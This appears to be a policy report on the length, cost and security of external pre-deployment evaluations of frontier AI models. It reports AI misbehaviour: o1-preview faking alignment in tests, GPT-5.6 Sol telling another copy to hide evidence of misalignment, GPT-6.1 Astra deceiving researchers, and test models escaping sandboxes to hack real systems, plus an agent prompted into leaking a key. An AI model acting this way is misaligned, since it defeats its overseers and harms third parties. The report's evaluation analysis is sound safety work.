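An evaluator can learn little from a model's good behaviour in a test if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Apollo tried to measure this in 2024 with o1-preview. It told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, and let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. Apollo used two versions of the scenario that differed only in what the model found out about its deployment. In one, it found evidence that it would be deployed only if it complied with the developers' goals. In the other, it found evidence that it was already deployed, with little oversight.

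According to OpenAI's system card, o1-preview sometimes chose the option that the developers wanted during tests by Apollo Research, and wrote that it would work towards its own goal once deployed. Apollo had built an artificial situation and pushed the model hard to pursue its goal, so the result shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Apollo's staff believed that o1-preview could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but they had not designed the tests to rule out that it could.

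The rule of three can be used to estimate how much this problem weakens the bound. Suppose a model recognises 95% of test runs and always behaves well in them. Only 60 of the 1,200 runs then provide evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on bad events rises from 0.25% to about 5%. With 300 runs, it rises from 1% to about 18%. If the model recognises every test, neither number of runs gives any bound. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, because it can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

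METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the environment METR was testing it in. OpenAI also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, since it would probably have caught and reported more worrying tendencies too. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

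Extra time can still help in this situation if evaluators use it to make tests more realistic. Deeper access can also help. Anthropic, for example, repeated some of its behavioural audits of Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts cannot do that, however long they have.

### Hidden properties and missing information

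Prompting can miss a danger even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs by sampling. If only one prompt in a million triggers a dangerous behaviour, 300 randomly chosen prompts have a 0.03% chance of including one that does, and 1,200 have a 0.12% chance. Skilled red-teamers should do better than random sampling, but only if they have some idea of where to look.

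Evaluators with access to a model's internals can use its internal signals to guide an attack, or change its computations to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods found harmful behaviour that testing by prompts had missed. The evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights, and as of January 2026 the paper reported no pilot by an outside evaluator on a closed model. Any estimate of how much they would add for the leading closed models is therefore an extrapolation.

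An evaluator can train a model further on examples of a task and see how quickly its performance improves, which gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. Developers can also provide a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final checkpoint. This saves the evaluator days of working around refusals and makes it easier to tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

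Some gaps can be filled only with information that testing cannot provide. After its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than a successful measurement by METR would have been, because it relies partly on the developer's evidence.

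METR's earlier work on Opus 4.6 relied even more on documents. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. Such a review can assess the developer's whole argument for safety, including evidence that outsiders would never see in a test. An evaluator who spent the same five weeks prompting the model would have learned different things, but could not have checked that argument.

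### The version that people use

A test result applies to the version the evaluator tested. When OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024, an employee who posts as Roon said it should be better than the checkpoint behind some of the published benchmark scores (quoted in thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*). An upper bound on the weaker checkpoint's abilities would not have held for the released model.

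Anthropic deals with this partly by counting the highest score any snapshot achieved, because different snapshots were strongest in different areas. Its slow biology trials used an earlier snapshot, so it compared automated test scores to check that the released model was similarly capable.

That comparison is quick and sensible, but it can miss differences in ability when both models score near the top of a test, and Anthropic's automated tests for the higher biology threshold were largely saturated. The other automated tests may have been more informative. If they weren't, a long trial on an early snapshot would provide less assurance about the released model than its length suggests.

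A model's abilities can also grow after release. UK AISI lists new tools, longer inputs and further training by the developer as reasons to test again, along with better scaffolds and elicitation methods from outside researchers. A month of testing before release cannot cover a scaffold that somebody invents the following year. It also cannot prevent harm that a model causes inside the company before the final version exists.

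### Trading depth and information for time

When a developer can't offer evaluators more days, it can help them learn more in the days they have. Sharing the model's next-word probabilities, usually given as log-probabilities, is the simplest example. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "yes". An evaluator who can only sample replies needs about 3,000 runs, or 50 days at 60 runs a day, for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single run.

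Access to log-probabilities also makes average scores more precise. Suppose a test has 300 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of each score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between the questions and 0.09 from randomness in the sampled answers. Log-probabilities remove the second part, so the standard error of the average falls from 2.9 percentage points to 2.3. Without them, the evaluator would need about 470 questions to get the same precision, so five days of testing with log-probabilities are as precise as nearly eight days without them.

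Log-probabilities work best when the answer is a word or a letter. They are much less useful for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because the probability of success depends on every path the agent might take, and the evaluator would still have to sample those paths. They also don't solve the problems of broken tools, poor scaffolds or models that recognise tests. They can replace extra runs, but extra runs are only a small part of what METR lacked with o1-preview or what Apollo lacked with Opus 4.6.

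Evaluators often need more time to use more powerful forms of access. Before testing a further-trained model, an evaluator has to prepare the data, run the training and check that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. Studying a model's internals requires new methods for each model and people who know how to use them. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest more than 20 business days for their highest level of access, which combines white-box methods with comprehensive information.

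A developer should check the numbers before offering evaluators deeper access in place of more time, as an invented example shows. Suppose prompting alone could reveal half of all dangerous properties, while white-box access could reveal 90% but took eight days to set up. If both then followed the same curve as before, the detection probability in a ten-day window would be 28% for prompting and 13% for white-box access. In a twenty-day window, it would be 40% for prompting and 56% for white-box access. The two probabilities would be equal at just under 14 days.

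Information from the developer can save evaluators time or use it up. A system prompt or a description of the developer's scaffold takes minutes to read and may save days of guessing. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a guide to setting up its own scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol. Full internal reports and transcripts, however, could take up most of a one-week window. A developer with only a week to offer would probably help evaluators most by sending the short documents before the window opens and providing log-probabilities and a version of the model without safeguards from the first day.

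## The work that evaluator access makes for a developer

The developer's staff have to prepare the version of the model without safeguards, send the documents and answer the evaluator's questions. Developers describe this burden in general terms and don't seem to have published hours or costs. It helps to consider the tasks separately, because some take as much work for a week of access as for a month.

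| Work | What it involves | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Confidentiality, publication rights, security terms | Each new evaluator; much less for a repeat |
| Technical set-up | Accounts, connections, special versions of the model | Each new version or configuration |
| Liaison | Arranging meetings, passing on requests | Every day |
| Engineering help | Fixing faults, advising on how to get the most out of the model | Mostly the first days, then each new kind of test |
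| Computing | Running the model for the evaluator | Each run |
| Supervision of sensitive access | Watching for leaks and misuse | Every day |
| Answers to questions | Finding facts, clearing them for disclosure | Each question |
| Review of the draft report | Checking for secrets and errors | Each report |

Only the work of liaison and supervision increases directly with the length of access. Longer access usually also leads to more runs and more questions, but a developer can cap the runs, and many of the questions come up in the first week.

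Some of the work comes from the developer's own contract terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Under these contracts, whatever an assessor produces by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's staff therefore have to read every such report, however short the evaluation.

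Set-up takes longer when evaluators need different things, because someone has to build and check a separate configuration for each combination. According to OpenAI, organisations testing for cyber and biological risks used models both with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's reasoning. Some also needed a guarantee that OpenAI would keep no copy of their data.

The best public description of the continuing work covers UK AISI's attempts to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to a repost of OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the two teams meet roughly weekly and repeatedly probe, strengthen and retest the safeguards, using configurations made for particular tests. Much of the expense comes from repairing safeguards, and a developer that wants them to work would have to pay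 for those repairs no matter who found the flaws.

Knowledgeable staff also spend time answering evaluators' questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, then supplied further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. OpenAI did similar work when it asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat those tests, so OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing results, collecting recommendations and recording why it rejected some of them, which saved computing but took more staff time.

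### Anthropic's complaint and the reply to it

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an early audit by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but it needed "significant science and engineering support". Providing full-time help took resources away from Anthropic's own evaluations.

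AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* objects that Anthropic never explained why the work was so demanding. It accepts that deep access might be a hard engineering problem, but questions how sharing a programming interface could be. Such an interface lets outside software send prompts to the model and receive its answers, and developers already run one for their customers.

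Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection. It gave Stanford researchers this kind of access for HELM, a broad set of standard tests, and reports that this required no significant engineering effort. But the results were misleading. Claude's training at the time relied on a particular text format, which the researchers left out because they had to prompt every company's model in the same way. After the dangerous-capability audit, Anthropic also concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods.

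Access without engineering help can be cheap, but evaluators may not bring out the model's full capabilities. The help is part of what makes the evaluation worth having, so a developer that saves money by withholding it gets less assurance from each day of access.

The 2023 account is probably a poor guide to how much work a routine evaluation makes for a developer now. It describes one of the first audits of its kind, and evaluators have since built better tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit can use. A team that has tested a developer's last five models should also need less help from that developer than a newcomer would.

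More recent industry statements still include few numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an association of leading developers, notes that fully repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing that "impose real costs". Repeating the tests requires a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, down to the exact prompts, which are often difficult to provide. The developer has to write these records only once if it can give them to several evaluators.

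The same report says that outside specialists can also benefit a developer by adding to its testing capacity, for example by designing biological tests that its own staff don't have the expertise to design. Some developers may not value this help. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post recalls an employee of one company calling external evaluators "very slow" and saying that the company was far better at eliciting its models' abilities. The remark is second-hand and the employee is unnamed, but someone who holds that view will resent spending even a few hours supporting evaluators.

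### What could leak

Access also creates security risks. The least technical is that an evaluator could reveal that a model exists, what it can do or when it will come out, all of which competitors would like to know.

Evaluators may also learn trade secrets without seeing any internal documents. Log-probabilities make a short evaluation more precise, but Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that they can also reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. In early 2026, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk report.

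Weaknesses in safeguards are the most dangerous thing to leak, because attackers can immediately use a working method for getting past a filter. The version of the model without safeguards could help with a cyberattack if a malicious evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, got hold of it. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but possible.

Besides using the codenames and confidentiality levels described earlier, METR makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. The rules also cover bets on public prediction markets about topics on which staff may have inside knowledge, and calendar entries, because a meeting's title can appear on the screen outside a conference room.

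Two incidents in 2026 tested these precautions, according to METR (2026). In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page written largely by AI. A flaw in the software silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to reach a developer's models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

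The key worked only for public models because the researcher had no access to sensitive ones, so METR's practice of limiting access reduced the damage. But METR took a long time to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal. It also had no spending limit on the key.

In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, and the database wrongly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, although they had probed that part of the system in passing.

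Sensitive data was therefore exposed in May, even if nobody took it. The exposed data was stored transcripts, so closing an access window sooner would not necessarily have protected it. Shutting a live connection ends the risk from that connection, but any data the evaluator has stored remains at risk until the evaluator deletes it.

Security work can also reduce the time an evaluator has for testing. When METR learned that it was a target of an attack, it turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the attack's scope. An evaluator that had to do this for three days would lose most of a five-day testing window, but it could recover if the window were 20 business days.

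### When the model leaves the test

A newer problem is that the model may do damage outside the test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported two such cases in August. UK AISI had given models internet access and switched off filters against hacking for an exercise in breaking into simulated networks. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services.

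In the second case, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. A target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site.

OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and what it expects for isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping conditions. The two sides can settle most of these before an evaluation starts, but somebody has to do the monitoring every day. High-risk evaluations will probably need more supervision as models improve, so each extra day may mean more work for the developer even if evaluators get easier to work with.

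### Which safeguards save staff time

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage both the security risk and the demands on staff with methods from other industries. But many of the security methods also need staff, and a developer may have few people with the right experience, or none with time to spare.

Serving as liaison takes up part of one person's week. Having a liaison saves time if researchers would otherwise get the same requests from several people, but it saves little in a small evaluation with few questions. Standard terms are a clearer gain because, once both sides have accepted them, lawyers can start the next evaluation from an agreed text, although adopting them the first time still takes work.

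Least-privilege access means that evaluators can reach only what their role requires. Someone has to decide what that is and revisit the decision whenever a test needs something else, which adds work during the window and may delay the evaluator. Accounts that expire automatically are easy to set up and save the developer from having to remember to close them. However, they have to be renewed if the window is extended, and an account that expires halfway through a long run wastes both the evaluator's and the developer's time.

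Audit trails automatically record who connected and what they did, but they prevent little unless somebody reads the alerts. The paper also suggests on-site reading rooms with escorts, which need staff for every hour the evaluator is there.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees their test questions could train a model to pass, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne's *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy. Protecting the questions limits how closely a developer can supervise. A company that keeps no copies of an evaluator's prompts can still see who connected and how many tokens they used, but it can't check later whether the prompts were part of the agreed test.

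### An illustrative budget

If five employees support an evaluation full-time for 20 business days, and each costs $4,000 a day, the total is 5 × 20 × $4,000 = $400,000. Over 230 working days, that daily rate comes to $920,000 a year per person, so it has to include shares, overheads and some allowance for the work the employees would otherwise have done.

Five full-time people is a lot, though. That would fit the help Anthropic described in 2023 better than the short bursts of work by OpenAI in METR's 2025 log. The table compares it with two lighter arrangements, which separate one-off work from daily work. All the staffing levels are assumptions.

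| Support | One-off work | Daily work | 5 business days | 20 business days | Each extra day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time team | None | 5 people | $100,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Moderate help | 20 person-days | 2.5 people | $130,000 | $280,000 | $10,000 |
| Plain access | 10 person-days | 0.5 people | $50,000 | $80,000 | $2,000 |

When evaluators need moderate help, a 20-day window costs the developer only about twice as much as a 5-day one. Extending an evaluation from 5 to 20 days adds between $30,000 and $300,000, depending almost entirely on how many people the developer must keep on it. If four organisations test the model at once and each needs moderate help for 20 days, the total is $1.12 million, less any costs they can share. These figures exclude revenue lost if the release is delayed, which could be far larger.

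The developer also bears the cost of computing. The theft from METR gives an idea of how large this cost can get, since the thief used $600,000 of computing at list prices in three weeks, or $200,000 a week. An ordinary evaluation may use much less, and the developer's cost per token is presumably below the list price, unless the evaluator's runs displace paying customers. A usage cap keeps this cost down, but it also reduces what the evaluator can learn.

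The security risk could cost the developer as much as staff salaries. If each day of live access carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that cost the developer $100 million, the expected loss would be $10,000 a day, the same as the cost of moderate staff support. Nobody knows the real probability of a leak, and it surely differs between plain prompting and access to a model's internals.

A budget in dollars may also leave out the main constraint, which is skilled staff. A rich company can afford $400,000, but it can't quickly hire five more people who understand its unreleased model. If it has 20 people testing for dangerous capabilities and assigns five to help outside evaluators for four weeks, it gives up a quarter of its own testing capacity just before a release. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the outsiders find that the company's own staff would have missed.

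### What it costs the evaluator

A longer window is of little use to an evaluator who can't afford to staff it. At an assumed $2,000 a day each, four testers cost $40,000 for five business days and $160,000 for twenty, not including tests or computing.

Building the tests takes more work. Anthropic reports that BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, took about two person-years of work, spread across eight people and six months. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed a full week to get it running. AI Lab Watch estimates that developing a suite of dangerous-capability tests takes around 10,000 hours. Four people working eight-hour days for 20 business days can do 640 hours, about 6% of that. Most of the work has to happen between access windows, so evaluators need funding even when no developer is waiting for results.

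Some tests also need expensive materials. A benchmark with ten unpublished software flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million at the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp gave Axios, and Canal would have to bid for the flaws against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer dismissed the problem and told Canal to let its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

Computing can be a large expense for testers who have to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for the research group's computing budget alone, followed by $22.7 million in general support in October. Security is another expense, and a new organisation has to pay for it before its first test, because the Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect sensitive access before they receive it. After its two incidents, METR hired a head of security and bought more help from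 outside consultants.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the result. Some decline. METR accepts only the free use, and it also restricts who may donate to it. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes was open to donations from individual employees of frontier developers, within limits. A donation page for METR now rules them out, which suggests the policy has become stricter.

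METR can nevertheless raise a lot of money. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At the assumed rate, that would pay for more than 400 evaluations, each by four people over 20 business days, which is far more than METR could staff. Barnes says the main constraint on METR's work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, because it competes for them with the companies it evaluates. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. If several developers release models in the same month, these organisations may have to leave part of a longer window unused.

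## What a later release costs

An outside evaluator can have a model for a month without delaying its release by a day, provided the developer needs that month for other work. Before a launch, the developer also runs its own tests, builds safeguards, arranges computing capacity and writes the system card. The release waits for whatever finishes last, so an evaluation causes a delay only if it outlasts everything else:

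release delay = max(0, evaluation time − time needed for the remaining work)

Both times run from the day the evaluator gets access. The "max" is the larger of the two, because an evaluation that finishes early doesn't bring the release forward.

Suppose an evaluation takes 20 business days. If the developer needs 25 business days to finish its safeguards, the evaluation does not delay the release. If only five business days of other work remain, it delays the release by 15 business days, or three weeks.

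Past releases come close to both cases. METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so 20 business days of testing would just have fitted. With o1-preview, METR had access to an earlier version first and received the model itself on 3 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI released it on 12 September. Testing that version for 20 business days would have taken until 30 September and delayed the release by about two and a half weeks. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by counting METR's time with the earlier version, at the risk that the results wouldn't hold for the final one.

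When several evaluators work at the same time, only the slowest can delay the release. Four 20-day evaluations take 20 days if they run at the same time and 80 days if they run one after another.

The formula leaves out repair time. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw on the last day and the developer needs two weeks to fix it, the release slips by two weeks even though the evaluation finished on schedule. Counting those weeks as a cost of evaluation would be odd, since the flaw already existed and would otherwise have reached users.

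Schedules are also uncertain, which makes some delay likely even when the plan has none. If the remaining work is equally likely to take 15, 20 or 25 business days, a 20-day evaluation delays the release by five days in the first case and not at all in the other two, an average of 1.7 days. A 25-day evaluation delays it by ten, five and zero days, an average of five. The five extra days of testing therefore add 3.3 days of delay on average.

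Developers don't seem to publish the schedules that would show how often outside testing is the last step to finish before a release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) does say that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in that model's safeguards and strengthening them. An outside evaluation run alongside this work could have lasted just as long without delaying the release.

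### The revenue at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. That is about $185 million a day. Most of this revenue would continue during a delay because customers could keep using the existing models, so the developer would lose only what the new model would have added.

If a new model adds 5% to revenue, which is purely an assumption, each calendar day of delay puts about $9.2 million at stake. A delay of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, puts $259 million at stake, or about $13 million per business day. That is more than a thousand times the $10,000 that an extra day of moderate staff support cost in the earlier budget, so staff costs hardly matter if an evaluation delays a release.

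The result depends heavily on how much the new model adds:

| Delay | Model adds 1% | Model adds 5% | Model adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 business days | $13 million | $65 million | $259 million |
| 15 business days | $39 million | $194 million | $776 million |
| 20 business days | $52 million | $259 million | $1.03 billion |

A minor update probably belongs in the first column. Models that can do much more than their predecessors have the greatest need for a long evaluation, and they are also likely to earn the most.

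Some of this money is only postponed. A software company that wants the new model to rewrite an old program may start four weeks later and pay the developer the same amount. At an interest rate of 10% a year, postponing $259 million by 28 days costs about $2 million. But a subscriber who would have joined on launch day pays for four fewer weeks, and the developer never recovers that money. If half of the $259 million is lost and half postponed, the cost is about $130 million, nearly all of it from the lost half.

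The developer loses less profit than revenue because it doesn't have to pay for the computing that the extra use would have needed. But customers who leave for a rival may stay away long after the delay ends. If a four-week delay drove away customers who bring in 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and they stayed away for a year, Anthropic would lose about $670 million in sales. The loss could therefore exceed $259 million, which is a greater concern for developers with close rivals.

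### Four weeks in a close race

The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. A leading developer that delayed its release by 28 days would launch about two months ahead of the best open-weight model instead of three.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the competition similarly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. Four weeks is 8% to 15% of a six-to-12-month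 lead. Amodei gives that lead as an upper limit, so it is compatible with Raschka's shorter estimate.

Delays add up only if the developer stops work on its next model while it waits to release the current one. If its researchers keep working, every release comes out four weeks later than it would have, but the gap stays at four weeks. If they stop, three such delays in a row put the developer 84 days behind, nearly the whole three-month lead. A rule that delays only the release therefore sets a developer back much less than one that also stops its research.

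Competition can lead two developers to test for less time than either would like. Suppose developers A and B each choose between an outside evaluation of five business days and one of 20, and the longer one delays the release by three weeks. All the amounts below are invented.

- Each 20-day evaluation is worth $100 million to both companies. It lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost each of them $10 billion, through new restrictions and frightened customers.
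- A company that delays alone loses $200 million in sales, and half of this goes to its rival.
- If both delay, customers have nowhere better to go and mostly wait, so each company loses only $50 million.

The table gives the resulting gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both companies testing for five days.

| | B tests for 5 days | B tests for 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for 5 days** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +200, B: −100 |
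| **A tests for 20 days** | A: −100, B: +200 | A: +150, B: +150 |

If B tests for five days, A breaks even by testing for five days and loses $100 million by testing for 20. If B tests for 20 days, A gains $200 million by testing for five days and $150 million by testing for 20. A does better with the shorter test whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore test for five days and gain nothing, although each would have gained $150 million if both had tested for 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds both companies would solve it.

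With other numbers, the companies may not need a binding rule. If the accident would cost each company more than $20 billion, each would test for 20 days whatever the other did. If it would cost each between $15 billion and $20 billion, each would test for 20 days if it expected the other to, so a public promise that both believed might be enough. The companies also face this choice again with every model, so either can respond to a rival's short test the next time.

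Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that competition can also push standards up. Amodei reports that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect, according to Amodei. These effects would reduce the $200 million loss shown in the table for a company that delays alone.

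Amodei heads a company with an interest in this argument, and he puts no figure on the effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to the front, Anthropic also induces its rivals to race. He adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes fails to. Both effects could be real, but nothing in Amodei's account shows that customers and recruits care about the length of outside evaluations in particular, which is what matters here.

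An agreement between American companies would also leave out developers elsewhere. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. This is a strong argument against relying on one country for a slowdown of years, but a much weaker one against a four-week evaluation, which fits inside even a three-month lead.

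### Delays that developers accepted in 2026

Three delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that developers will sometimes hold back a model despite the competition. According to the reasons the companies gave, none of the delays happened because an outside evaluator needed more time.

The first was the staggered release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview for a small group of partners at the US government's request. The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The concern was how people might misuse such a capable model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

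The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported at the time that OpenAI seemed to expect the preview to last a couple of weeks. The preview lasted 13 days, and OpenAI made the model public on 9 July after a review by CAISI, the government's testing centre. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and that Altman spoke of "many changes" during the talks.

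Of the three delays, this one comes closest to a developer holding a release for an evaluator, because CAISI tests models. But OpenAI attributed the delay to the government's request, which was about who should have the model. As a side effect, the preview gave outside testers extra time, since OpenAI had them keep attacking the safeguards while the first partners used the model.

OpenAI's own researchers prompted the second delay. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal testing, the new model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model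 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

The Associated Press described the decision as a delay and Gangwar described it as a cancellation, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. The difference affects the cost, because a delayed model can still earn money later, whereas the developer of a cancelled model has to hope that a successor makes up the lost revenue. OpenAI had at least released a strong model only weeks before, so its customers weren't left with an old one.

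Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, moves the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the delay doesn't directly postpone a release. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

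Some of the coverage confused this with a separate decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. But the quoted passage from Amodei's essay concerns other models, whose general release Anthropic had recently paused because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests or answers, weren't good enough. In the same passage, Amodei writes that Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei calls such delays costly but doesn't give their length or cost.

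If the six-week delay in pretraining postpones the release by six weeks, and the model would have added 5% to revenue at the third-quarter rate, the delay would cost Anthropic about $388 million in revenue. The real figure could be much lower, because Anthropic may make up some of the time later or find that another part of the work would have held up the release anyway. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the delay also involves moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build Anthropic's models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

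Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%. But this is weak evidence that delays cost developers little. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so investors may have been reacting to those.

The three cases show that a leading developer can survive a delay of two to six weeks, but not that developers would accept the same delay for a routine evaluation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had already seen the model misbehave, whereas a fixed evaluation period would postpone a release before anyone knew whether there was a problem. A developer is likely to resent that more, even if the delay is the same length.

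When a developer delays a release to improve safeguards, outside evaluators can also use that time without delaying the release further. If Anthropic needs four weeks to improve its classifiers, for example, an evaluator can test the underlying model during those weeks. The evaluator would still need some time with the finished classifiers, but far less than if all the testing started then.

### What users wait for

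Customers also lose when a release is delayed, and the developer's revenue doesn't include that loss. If customers would have got $2 of benefit for every $1 they spent on the new model, they lose $259 million in the four-week example, in addition to the developer's loss. Those who postpone their work lose less, and everyone still has the previous model. These losses have to be weighed against the harm a dangerous model could do if it came out too early, which also falls largely on people outside the company.

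When OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 preview, it wrote that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It also judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If so, a delay leaves some flaws unfixed for longer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. A preview can reduce the problem by giving defenders access first, though it also gives a few chosen organisations an advantage over everyone else.

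The stakes are even higher in medicine. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If progress towards a cure depended entirely on the newest model, a four-week delay would mean four more weeks of deaths from that disease. But progress will rarely depend on the model alone, because researchers also need laboratory work and clinical trials, which often take years. The delay formula therefore applies to them too. A model that arrives four weeks late delays a treatment only if the researchers had nothing else to wait for.

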